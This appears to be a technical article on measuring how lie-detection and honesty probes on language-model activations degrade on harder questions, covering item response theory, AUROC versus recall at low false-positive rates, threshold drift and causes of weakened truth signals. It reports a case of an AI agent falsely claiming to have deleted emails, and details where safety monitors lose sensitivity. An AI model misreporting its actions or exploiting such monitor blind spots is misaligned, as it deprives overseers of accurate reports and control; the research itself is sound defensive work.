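| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy | F1 | Implied share flagged | Third-dimension ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.742 | 0.625 | 0.626 | 50% | 0.49 |
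| Entropy | 0.603 | 0.606 | 0.635 | 58% | 0.84 |
| LogRank | 0.621 | 0.656 | 0.703 | 66% | 1.58 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.686 | 75% | 2.00 |
| LRR | 0.538 | 0.573 | 0.672 | 80% | 1.87 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.421 | 0.505 | 0.665 | 98% | 1.23 |

Among the 11 statistical detectors, the implied share of texts flagged and the third-dimension ability have a rank correlation of about 0.8. Trained classifiers, such as RoBERTa-Large, don't fit the pattern as well. So the main "ability" in this fit may be largely a readiness to answer "machine". In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, the text parameters were associated far more strongly with the true label than with subject area or length, which is consistent with this interpretation.

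The fit did help in choosing a subset of 2,088 texts to represent the different regions of the fitted space. This subset largely preserved the pattern of accuracies across detectors, though several detectors scored higher on it than on the full set. But the circularity trap applies to the texts' difficulty estimates, which come from the detectors' own errors.

### How a lean towards one answer distorts difficulty

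A monitor that answers "false" whenever it is unsure will get most false items right and many true ones wrong. Item response theory uses only whether each response is correct, so the true items get higher difficulty estimates.

Suppose a probe's scores on true and false items follow normal curves whose averages lie one standard deviation apart. With the threshold halfway between the averages, the probe is right on 69% of each kind. If the threshold rises by half a standard deviation, the probe calls fewer statements true, and it is right on 84% of false items and 50% of true ones. The evidence in the activations has not changed, but in a Rasch fit the true items now appear 1.7 units harder than the false ones. With the floor fixed at 0.5, the true items have no finite difficulty, because 50% accuracy is what the formula predicts for an infinitely hard item.

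Face-identification tests, which usually ask people whether two photographs show the same person, have this problem. Jeckeln and colleagues explain that a cautious observer who answers "different" when in doubt makes pairs of different people look easy and pairs of the same person look hard. Measures such as AUROC account for this bias across a whole test, but they can't correct a single item, because a same-person pair can never produce a false alarm. Response bias also distorts comparisons between groups. Forensic examiners avoid the confident ends of a rating scale, so many items seem harder for them than for students, even though examiners are better at the task.

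Jeckeln and colleagues addressed this problem by asking participants to pick the odd one out of three photographs, two of one person and one of a similar-looking other, so there was no "same" or "different" answer to favour. The 197 students averaged 69% correct on the 225 items, with individual scores from 37% to 89%, where guessing would give 33%. The face-recognition algorithm whose similarity scores the researchers had used to pick the photographs got only 14%, as they intended.

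Sharma and colleagues found a similar bias toward "True" in students answering ordinary true/false questions. Among 1,575 students who had answered at least ten of them, 77% chose "True" more often than "False". Students were right on 77% of questions whose answer was "True" and 64% of those whose answer was "False". The gap remained after the researchers controlled for each question's teaching purpose and the number of students who had answered it.

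The equivalent of the odd-one-out test for a monitor uses pairs of statements that differ only in the fact being tested, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". The monitor is right if it scores the true statement higher, so it needs no threshold, and guessing still gives 50%. In use, though, a monitor scores a single statement and does need a threshold. For that case, an evaluator can fit separate curves to true and false items. If the curves diverge as difficulty rises, the monitor is becoming more biased towards one answer on hard items, which an average over both kinds would hide.

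### Checking the other assumptions

If we give a monitor a single θ, we assume that one ability explains its results across the whole test. This assumption was wrong for text detectors. The detector NPR had an AUROC of 0.86 on scientific abstracts and 0.50 on Yelp reviews.

The assumption of a single ability also failed in the largest fit of item response theory to AI safety tests so far. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, collected the responses of 192 language models to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The test takers were the models, not monitors, and a "correct" response was, for example, refusing a harmful request or answering truthfully. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, and three factors explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues called these three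 factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so in an average "safety" score, losses on harmless requests would partly cancel gains on harmful ones. An honesty probe's score could likewise combine separate abilities, such as those for negated and affirmative sentences, or for mathematics and history. A simple check is to fit each kind of item separately. If a probe's θ differs greatly between kinds, the values shouldn't be averaged.

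The study also suggests that discrimination estimates can be unstable when there are few test takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into halves, picked the 25 most discriminating questions in one half, and refitted them in the other. On two of the benchmarks, the questions kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination. Adding prior distributions that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised this to 68% and 76%. If well over a hundred language models give such unstable estimates, a few dozen related probes will need strong priors too. Assuming that all questions discriminate equally would simplify the model, but it isn't clearly justified. Likelihood tests rejected that assumption on all eight benchmarks, although a stricter criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured it on seven.

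The formula also assumes that errors are independent once ability and difficulty are taken into account. Sharma and colleagues checked this by correlating the model's residuals (the differences between actual and predicted responses) for each pair of questions. Only 1.1% of pairs had correlations above 0.2 or below −0.2. For probes, correlated errors between test takers are more worrying, and they can be checked by correlating the residuals of each pair of probes across items.

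*FIBER* relies on this assumption to combine the verdicts of several text detectors with the score of Fast-DetectGPT. In cross-validation on familiar kinds of text, the combination raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.664. On a different collection of texts, it scored 0.889, below the 0.922 of Fast-DetectGPT alone. Fitting to the first collection slightly hurt performance on the second, which suggests that item parameters estimated on labelled questions may not transfer well to new ones.

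Finally, the fitted curve can only fall as difficulty rises, so it would miss a dip in the middle. A monitor might do badly on items of middling difficulty and better on very hard ones, perhaps because the hard ones come from a subject with distinctive wording. METR compared its logistic curve with methods that average results over nearby task lengths, and the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods. An evaluator can make the same kind of comparison for a probe by plotting its accuracy in bands of difficulty next to the fitted curve. Each band needs many items. In the worked example, accuracy is 0.59 at b = 2 and 0.52 at b = 3, and each band needs more than 400 items for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

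## Finding the difficulty at which a monitor stops being informative

As questions get harder, a monitor's fitted accuracy curve approaches chance but never reaches it, so its verdicts never become completely uninformative. An evaluator therefore has to set a standard for usefulness, such as catching at least half of all lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. The cut-off is the difficulty beyond which the monitor fails that standard, and the same monitor can have very different cut-offs under different standards.

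### Modelling scores instead of verdicts

The monitor's accuracy depends on where the operator puts the threshold. Modelling the monitor's scores removes this dependence and lets us calculate every standard from one number. In the simplest model, the suspicion scores of honest answers follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of lies follow a normal curve of the same width with an average of δ. We call δ the separation, and it shrinks as questions get harder.

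If we pick one lie and one honest answer at random, the difference between their scores has an average of δ and a standard deviation of √2. The lie therefore scores higher with probability

AUROC = Φ(δ/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Only 1% of the honest curve lies above 2.33, so a threshold there flags 1% of honest answers, and

recall at 1% false positives = Φ(δ − 2.33).

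The table adds three other measures. Accuracy is Φ(δ/2) on a balanced test with the threshold halfway between the two averages. A balanced true/false label carries one bit of uncertainty, and a monitor verdict that is right with probability p removes 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of it. The last column is calculated for a case where 1% of answers are lies and the threshold flags 1% of honest answers.

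| Separation δ | AUROC | Accuracy | Bits per verdict | Recall at 1% false positives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 93% | 0.65 | 75% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 77% | 0.23 | 20% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% | 0.03 | 3% | 3% |

The last column is calculated for a hypothetical set of 10,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. The monitor flags 99 honest answers in every row, but the number of lies it flags falls from 75 to 20 to 3. When δ falls from 3 to 1.5, the monitor misses four lies in five, even though its AUROC is still 0.86, which many papers would report as a good result.

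A monitor's ability θ, the difficulty at which it is 75% accurate, is a generous cut-off for raising alarms. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a separation of δ = 1.35, at which recall is only 16% at a 1% false positive rate.

### How the standard moves the cut-off

Suppose a monitor's separation is 3 on items of difficulty b = 0 and falls by 1 for each unit of difficulty, so that AUROC reaches chance at b = 3. Each standard for calling the monitor informative requires some minimum separation, and the cut-off is the difficulty at which separation falls to that minimum.

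| Standard | Separation needed | Cut-off difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of at least 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| At least 0.1 bits per verdict | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| At least one flag in five is right (1% lies, 1% false positives) | 1.64 | 1.4 |
| Recall of at least 50% at 1% false positives | 2.33 | 0.7 |

The monitor fails the recall standard at a difficulty of 0.7, where its AUROC is still 0.95. An evaluator who waited for AUROC to approach 0.5 would set the difficulty cut-off almost two units too high for this use.

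The right standard depends on what the monitor is for. AUROC suits testing whether a model's activations contain any signal. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses it as the main measure for this reason and leaves strict false-positive limits to future work. For a monitor that raises alarms, recall at a low false-positive rate is more relevant, as *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes for high-stakes uses where monitoring is costly. Measuring information in bits is useful when a verdict is one of several pieces of evidence and no single flag triggers an action.

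The share of flags that are right is the easiest of these measures to explain to an operator, but it depends heavily on how common bad cases are. If questions are so hard that the model gets 30% of them wrong, about 59% of the flags from a wrong-answer monitor with a separation of 0.5 are right, compared with 3% when bad cases make up 1% of answers. The monitor still catches only 3% of the errors on the hard questions. The share of correct flags can rise with difficulty while the monitor gets worse, so evaluators should report it with recall and the base rate.

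### Measured gaps between AUROC and recall

Two studies from October 2026 report both AUROC and recall at 1% false positives for probes, so their results can be used to check the normal model. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. In their sycophancy data, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", and the reply either repeats the false claim or corrects it. They trained the probes on claims about subjects such as cities and companies, then tested them on held-out claims about the same subjects and on arithmetic.

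The second study, *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents in simulated everyday apps on tasks that pressured them to mislead the user. In one case, an agent used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A language model judged which reports were deceptive by comparing them with the record of the agent's actions. The researchers then replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probes therefore detect how GLM-4.7-Flash represents a misleading report and have no access to the agent's own activations.

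The expected recall in the table comes from converting each AUROC to a separation with the formula above. Except where noted, the sycophancy and high-stakes rows are for a probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

| Test | AUROC | Expected recall | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, familiar subjects | 0.974 | 66% | 87% |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.861 | 21% | 5% |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic (difference of averages at the last token) | 0.879 | 25% | 20% |
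| High stakes, prompts like the training data | 0.996 | 92% | 94% |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.755 | 9% | 7% |
| Deception, role-play (logistic probe averaged over tokens) | 0.706 | 6% | 8% |
| *AgentDecept*, false claims | 0.979 | 71% | 19% |
| *AgentDecept*, all deception | 0.943 | 46% | 18% |

The model is roughly right for high-stakes situations and role-play, but far off in other cases. On arithmetic, two probes with nearly the same AUROC had recalls of 5% and 20%. Neither study sorted its items by difficulty, so these figures show how AUROC and recall relate, but not at what difficulty either would fall.

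The 19% recall for false claims comes from 37 deceptive runs, of which the probe caught 7. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 34%, far below the expected 71%. Recall rose to 57% at 2% false positives and 100% at 5%, so most of the deceptive runs scored just below the strictest threshold. Zhang and colleagues also counted false positives per turn but recall per run, and runs averaged 16 turns. If false positives were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one in about 15% of honest runs, so the low recall looks even worse.

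The gap arises because AUROC averages over all pairs of honest and dishonest answers, while recall at 1% false positives depends on the highest 1% of honest scores. A few honest answers with unusually high scores can raise the threshold without much effect on AUROC. In the worked example with δ = 3, increasing the standard deviation of the honest scores from 1 to 1.5 lowers AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.95, but lowers recall from 75% to 31%.

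Scores can also bunch together near the threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal activity for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on a family of attacks that add a specially constructed string to a harmful request. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a rate of 7.6%.

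AUROC and recall can move in opposite directions. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained a refusal-predicting probe to focus on the region with few false positives. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while recall at a threshold meant to allow 10% false positives rose from 78% to 81%. Gao had already seen the test results when trying this, and a version trained for a 5% limit lowered recall, so it isn't a recommended training method. But it does show that the monitor with the higher AUROC can be the worse alarm.

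### Lost ranking and drifted thresholds

A monitor may fail on hard questions because lies no longer score higher than honest answers, or because all the scores have shifted and the old threshold is in the wrong place. A new threshold can fix the second problem, but only a better monitor can fix the first.

Suppose δ stays at 3, but every score on hard questions is one standard deviation higher than on easy ones. The threshold of 2.33 now flags 9% of honest answers instead of 1%, and if 1% of answers are lies, the share of flags that are correct falls from 43% to 9%. If scores on hard questions are one standard deviation lower instead, there are almost no false alarms, but recall drops from 75% to 37%. In both cases, AUROC among the hard questions is still 0.98. AUROC computed over easy and hard questions together would fall, because it would compare lies at one difficulty with honest answers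 at another, which is another reason to compute AUROC within bands of difficulty.

Tehabsim and colleagues observed drift when they moved detectors from curated prompts to real users' prompts. A linear probe with a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless curated prompts flagged 20% of harmless prompts from real users. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts cut that rate to 4%, but the average share of attacks caught also fell, from 95% to 71%. Some of the earlier detections had therefore depended on a threshold that flagged too many harmless prompts.

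*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a purer case of drift, in probes that predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On data where "ready" cases were rarer than in training, the old threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible threshold. Refitting it on eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap, but even the best threshold was at most 3 points more accurate than always answering "not ready". The probes did contain some information, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.76, but accuracy largely failed to show it because "not ready" cases were so common.

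Refitting the threshold helps much less when the monitor no longer ranks cases reliably. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests on 70 such requests, each paired with a closely matched harmless one. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on a broad test to between 0.70 and 0.86 on these pairs. The old thresholds wrongly flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Drift appears to explain only part of the problem, because the error rate was still between 23% and 33% after the threshold was refitted on matched pairs.

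A low balanced accuracy does not show whether a monitor has become worse at ranking answers or its threshold has drifted. When Cooney and colleagues moved a lie-detection probe from models prompted to lie to models trained to lie, its median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 and its balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.52. Worse ranking and a strict threshold can explain this result without any drift. They had set the threshold to flag only 1% of ordinary answers, and at that false-positive rate, the normal model with an AUROC of 0.75 predicts a recall of 9% and a balanced accuracy of 0.54. A threshold halfway between the average scores for honest and dishonest answers would give about 0.68, so an evaluator who assumed that placement would infer drift from the measured 0.52. The false-positive rate on the new data would help show whether the threshold drifted, and evaluators should report it for every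 difficulty band.

### Information about the monitor and about the item

In item response theory, item information is the Fisher information in a response, which measures how much the response reveals about the monitor's ability. An overseer wants to know how much the monitor's verdict reveals about the item, which is measured in bits. The two quantities are easy to confuse. The table compares them for the monitor used earlier to illustrate the accuracy curve, with θ = 1, a discrimination of 1.5 and a floor of 0.5.

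| Difficulty b | Accuracy | Item information about θ | Bits about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 91% | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 52% | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Items at difficulties −1 and 2 contribute equally to the estimate of the monitor's ability, θ, but the monitor's verdict resolves most of the uncertainty about the label at −1 and almost none at 2. An easy item provides little information about ability because nearly any competent monitor would get it right, which is also why the verdict on it can be trusted.

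Item information is still useful for deciding which items to label. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly chose the item with the most information at a language model's current estimated ability, then updated the estimate after each response. About ten items were enough to recover the model's score on several safety benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. An evaluator who can label only a few items could likewise choose ones near a monitor's suspected ability. If the cut-off is at a much lower difficulty than θ, as it is for strict alarm standards, the evaluator should label items near the cut-off instead.

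### Estimating the cut-off

To estimate the difficulty cut-off, an evaluator needs labelled items that weren't used to train the monitor or set its threshold, with difficulty scores that don't depend on the monitor's errors. Before looking at the results, the evaluator decides how well the monitor must perform to count as informative. The evaluator sorts the items into bands of difficulty, with enough positive and negative cases in each, and computes four measures for each band: AUROC, the false-positive rate at the existing threshold, recall at that threshold, and recall at a threshold refitted to the band.

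Each band's figure needs an interval, which the evaluator can compute with the bootstrap. The evaluator draws items from the band at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and recomputes the figure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Items that share a template or source should be drawn together, because their errors are not independent. A band passes if its whole interval is above the standard, fails if its whole interval is below, and is undecided if the interval includes the standard. The cut-off is somewhere between the last band that passes and the first that fails.

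Bajwa and Poesio's intervals show how much the number of items affects precision. On 54 examples, one deception probe had an AUROC of 0.82, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.93. On 742 examples, another probe's interval was narrower, from 0.67 to 0.74.

Fitting one regression to all the items uses the data more efficiently than separate bands. If y is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, the evaluator can fit

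score = k + m·b + (α − βb)·y + noise,

with scores measured in standard deviations of the noise. The coefficient m measures how far honest scores drift as difficulty b rises, and β measures how quickly the separation shrinks. For a standard that needs a separation of δ*, the cut-off difficulty is (α − δ*)/β. Repeating the whole fit on bootstrap samples gives an interval for the cut-off itself. The price is an assumption that separation falls in a straight line and that the noise is equally wide everywhere, so the evaluator should compare the fitted line with the separate bands.

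Reliable estimates near chance need many labels. To distinguish an accuracy of p from 50% with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the number of independent items is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

By this calculation, distinguishing a monitor from chance takes 29 items if its accuracy is 75%, about 190 if it is 60% and about 780 if it is 55%. Five difficulty bands of 780 items each would need 3,900 labelled items, nearly as many as there are contest problems in E2H-AMC. With only 100 items per band, a test will usually fail to distinguish a monitor that is 55% accurate from chance.

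Strict false-positive limits need many honest examples. Bajwa and Poesio left recall at 1% false positives blank for any test with fewer than 100 negative examples, because a single false alarm would exceed the limit. Even 100 are too few to be confident about the threshold. Gao gives the number of independent safe cases needed to be 95% confident that a threshold set at the highest observed score will flag no more than a share α of new safe cases. It is the smallest n for which (1 − α)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which is 59 for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

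Gao had only 23 such cases for a monitor of web-browsing agents. Even a 10% limit on false alarms requires 29, so Gao set no threshold, although the monitor had an AUROC of 0.874. For a monitor of agents exposed to malicious instructions in tool results, 100 cases were enough to set thresholds, but two versions with a 10% limit raised false alarms in 19% and 20% of test cases. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, and harder questions may not.

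Refitting a threshold requires only honest answers, but the evaluator needs the full number of them in each band being refit. Estimating recall also requires lies. With 100 lies in a band and a recall of 20%, the 95% interval extends about 8 percentage points on either side, even if the threshold is exactly right.

If the monitor still meets the standard in the hardest labelled band, the results give only a lower limit for the cut-off. Locating the cut-off would require extrapolating beyond the labelled range.

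## Why the internal signal weakens on harder questions

A monitor can get worse at separating true statements from false ones on hard questions because of the model or the probe. The model's activations may contain less information about truth because the model doesn't know the answer, hasn't worked it out by the layer the probe reads, or handles unfamiliar wording badly. Or the probe may miss information that is present, because the model represents truth along a different direction on hard questions or because the probe learned a feature that matches truth only on easy ones. These causes change the accuracy curve in different ways and have different remedies.

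### From one fact to five-city counts

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) wrote nine sets of true and false statements that take an increasing number of steps to check.

| Task | Steps needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
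| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: (six names) |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
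| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

The F tasks vary in how much processing they require, but all use the same knowledge of where cities are. Poulis and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last token's activations at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters each.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect from the early or middle layers. A model can solve F3 by checking two facts separately, even though it looks like a counting task. F4 needs a real count, and even a probe trained on F4 itself reached an AUROC of only 0.82 at layer 25 of 32. In tests with shorter lists, the drop came at three cities, and a fourth and fifth city made little further difference. Similarly, in arithmetic, a probe trained on one-operation sums did well on new sums of that kind, worse on sums with two operations and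 worse still on sums with three. A probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

The F3 probe, which was close to perfect on two-city lists, scored 0.57 on five-city lists. Transfer to the harder counting tasks was also poor in the other three models. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt raised the AUROC of the two-operation probe on simple facts to 0.96, but transfer to the counting tasks remained poor.

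Statement length is a confound because the harder statements are also longer. The results for shorter lists are some evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, since every added city lengthens the statement but only the third lowered the score much. But the F3 probe had only seen short lists, which may partly explain its failure on F4. A useful control would be to pad F0 statements with irrelevant city names to the length of F4 statements and check whether the F0 probe still works.

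### Signal absent and signal missed

AUROC fell from about 1.0 on F3 to 0.57 on F4 with the transferred probe. A freshly trained probe scored 0.82 on the same F4 activations, so 0.25 of the loss was signal that the transferred probe had not detected. No probe of this kind recovered the remaining 0.18.

The normal model of scores gives this split a simple form. Suppose the activations of true and false items form two normal clouds of the same shape. Call the difference between their averages Δ, and let the covariance Σ describe how much the activations vary within each cloud. A probe with direction w has the separation

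δ(w) = w·Δ / √(wᵀΣw).

The best possible direction is Σ⁻¹Δ, with separation δ_best. For any other direction,

δ(w) = r × δ_best,

where r is the cosine of the angle between the two directions after rescaling the activations to make the clouds round. If r is 1, the probe uses all the linear signal. If r is 0, the probe is at chance however much signal there is, and if r is negative, it ranks items in reverse.

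The fresh probe's AUROC of 0.82 corresponds to a separation of 1.29, and the transferred F3 probe's AUROC of 0.57 corresponds to 0.25. If the fresh probe is close to the best one, r for the F3 probe on F4 is 0.25/1.29, or about 0.19. Under the same model, the fresh probe has a recall of 15% at 1% false positives and the transferred probe has 2%, so even perfect transfer would not have produced a good alarm.

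Which part of the loss is larger depends on the scale. Missed signal is the larger part when the loss is measured in AUROC. But if we take the F3 probe's score on its own task to be 0.99, separation falls from 3.29 to 1.29 to 0.25, and the first drop, about two thirds of the total, is absent signal. An evaluator should therefore report both scores instead of a single percentage.

Poulis and colleagues argue that the models' inability to do the task can't explain the transfer failure, because a fresh probe can read the truth of F4 statements. This is a good argument about the missed part of the signal, but they didn't test whether the models could answer the counting questions. The part called "absent" could therefore reflect wrong counts, a nonlinear encoding, or information stored over another token. The fresh probe may also fall short of the best direction, since it was trained on only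 1,400 statements with 4,096 activations per token.

The calculation requires labels on the hard items, both to train the fresh probe and to score the two probes. The F4 items were easy to label because anyone can count the German cities in a list of five. When nobody can label the items, neither probe can be scored, and we can't tell whether a low separation comes from the model or the probe.

*How High Is 0.6?* describes a case in which the best possible score was known exactly. A small transformer learned to combine the results of simulated studies without seeing how much the studies' true effects varied. A probe for the studies' combined precision explained 64% of its variance on familiar data and 40% after a shift in the data. The most that any method could have explained from the same inputs also fell, from 82% to 47%. The probe recovered 78% of the range between a simple baseline and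 that ceiling before the shift, and 82% after it. Its score fell because the inputs had become less informative, although the raw scores alone would suggest a worse representation. The ceiling is unknown for real questions, and the nearest substitute is the score of a freshly trained probe.

### The model doesn't know the answer

If a model never learned a fact, its activations can't separate the true version from a plausible false one. Suppose the model knows a share k of the facts at some difficulty, and a truth probe is 95% accurate on those and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

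0.95k + 0.5(1 − k),

which is 86% when the model knows four facts in five and 59% when it knows one in five. This is the shape that the chance-floor formula describes. The decline should be clearest on a scale of difficulty for the model. On a human scale it will look more gradual, because questions of equal difficulty for people include some that the model knows and some that it doesn't.

A monitor that scores the model's own answers can behave quite differently, because guessing leaves a trace in the activations. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked models to complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model that answers "Chicago" is wrong but draws on a real association between Obama and Chicago, whereas a model that gives a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about is guessing. To tell these errors apart,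 they blocked information from the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers.

For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, detectors separated guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but separated association-driven errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and only indirectly whether the answer is true.

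This kind of monitor could even appear to improve on harder questions. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of the model's answers were guesses and 1% were association-driven errors. For the most-viewed, 34% were guesses and 14% were association-driven errors. Association-driven errors, which are hard to detect, therefore make up about 1% of errors on obscure subjects and 29% on famous ones. If a subject's popularity didn't affect how detectable each type of error is, the midpoints of the AUROC ranges would give an overall AUROC of 0.89 for obscure subjects and 0.81 for famous ones.

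That assumption may be too generous, because a detector can score well on mixed questions only by recognising obscure subjects. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared probes that predict a model's failures with a baseline, the failure rate of five other models on the same question. The baseline's AUROC was 0.86 to 0.93, against 0.58 to 0.72 for the probes. Difficulty shared across models is therefore enough to account for the probes' scores, although the comparison doesn't prove that the probes rely on it. A monitor that detects only difficulty would do well on a test that mixes easy and hard questions but perform no better than chance within any difficulty band.

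### The answer isn't ready at the layer being read

A model needs several layers to work out an answer, and a probe applied before it has done so will find nothing. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, measured this delay in Gemma 2 9B. When the prompt stated whether a flag was 0 or 1, a probe could read the value by layer 4. In another version of the task, the model had to infer the value from the lengths of two queues and a rule (for example, the flag is 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q). Probes in that version stayed at chance up to layer 16, then rose to a perfect AUROC by layer 24.

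A monitor fixed at layer 12 would therefore seem to work very well on stated values and be useless on inferred ones. As the number of steps increases, its accuracy should stay high until the computation no longer finishes by layer 12, then drop abruptly. The fitted curve would then have a large discrimination, *a*. The drop would be more gradual if accuracy were plotted against a measure only weakly related to the number of steps, such as question length.

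Researchers often use simple facts to choose which layer to probe, and that layer can be wrong for harder material. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe for one-operation sums scored about 0.65 at layer 12 of the Llama model, well below its peak at a later layer. Moving the probe later is a simple remedy, but later layers also contain more information about the model's upcoming output. In Jayabahu's models that gave false answers, some probes read the true value correctly in the middle layers but ranked it in reverse near the end.

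### The wording is unfamiliar

Hard questions often contain specialist vocabulary or unusual phrasing. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested whether changing only the form of a statement could weaken the signal, using typos, stray punctuation, reversed word order and translation into French and Spanish. It trained new probes on each altered version of the data, so the weakening can't come from probes failing to transfer from the original wording.

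On simple statements, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The loss from less predictable wording varied by model, with a standardised slope of −0.07 for a small Gemma model and −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest tested, so greater size did not prevent the loss. Translation weakened the signal more than its effect on predictability would suggest. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the decline, which was about as steep on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form (a slope of −0.67, against −0.53 for all questions).

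Milder changes of style weaken the signal less. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions in a patient's voice, as a clinical note and as an informal post. They trained probes on the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then changed one factor at a time.

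| Change from the training data | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New writing style | 0.10 |
| A different exam dataset, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| A different exam dataset, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Training on all four styles recovered about 0.06 on the new styles, so more than half of the style loss appears to be missed signal that varied training data can restore. The fall on MedMCQA has another source. AUROC barely changed when the researchers rewrote 100 of its questions in the style of the training questions (0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals). Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, but they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not test it directly.

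They also found that AUROC was at least as high on questions about rare diseases as on questions about common ones, in every combination of model and style. Rare conditions may have distinctive vocabulary that makes a wrong answer easier to spot. If wording rather than difficulty weakens a monitor, its accuracy will depend on how unusual the text is to the model, and may fall, stay flat or even rise as questions get harder for humans. Testing the monitor on simple facts written in the style of hard questions would show how much of any decline comes from style.

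### Truth has a different direction

A probe trained on trivia may fail on mathematics because the model represents correctness differently there. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise a model's correct answers on seven datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets had a cosine above 0.7, and each worked well on the other's dataset. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and how well probes transferred to the other dataset was 0.59.

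Training on the six other datasets together didn't solve the problem, and neither did searching for the best combination of their six directions. Azizian and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers as correct on a new task. The default threshold accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method accepted 9% of wrong answers, but it also accepted only 24% of correct ones.

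Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained a separate probe in Llama 3.3 70B on each of five domains (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics), and each probe worked well on the other four. The probes failed on sycophantic lies (AUROC of about 0.55), where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. But a single probe trained on all the domains, including sycophantic lies, did well on each of them.

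The two studies are more compatible than they appear from their titles. The successful joint probe was trained on labelled examples from every domain in the test, while Azizian and colleagues' probes failed when the target dataset was missing from training. A shared direction can exist even if it is impossible to find using only the domains that have labels.

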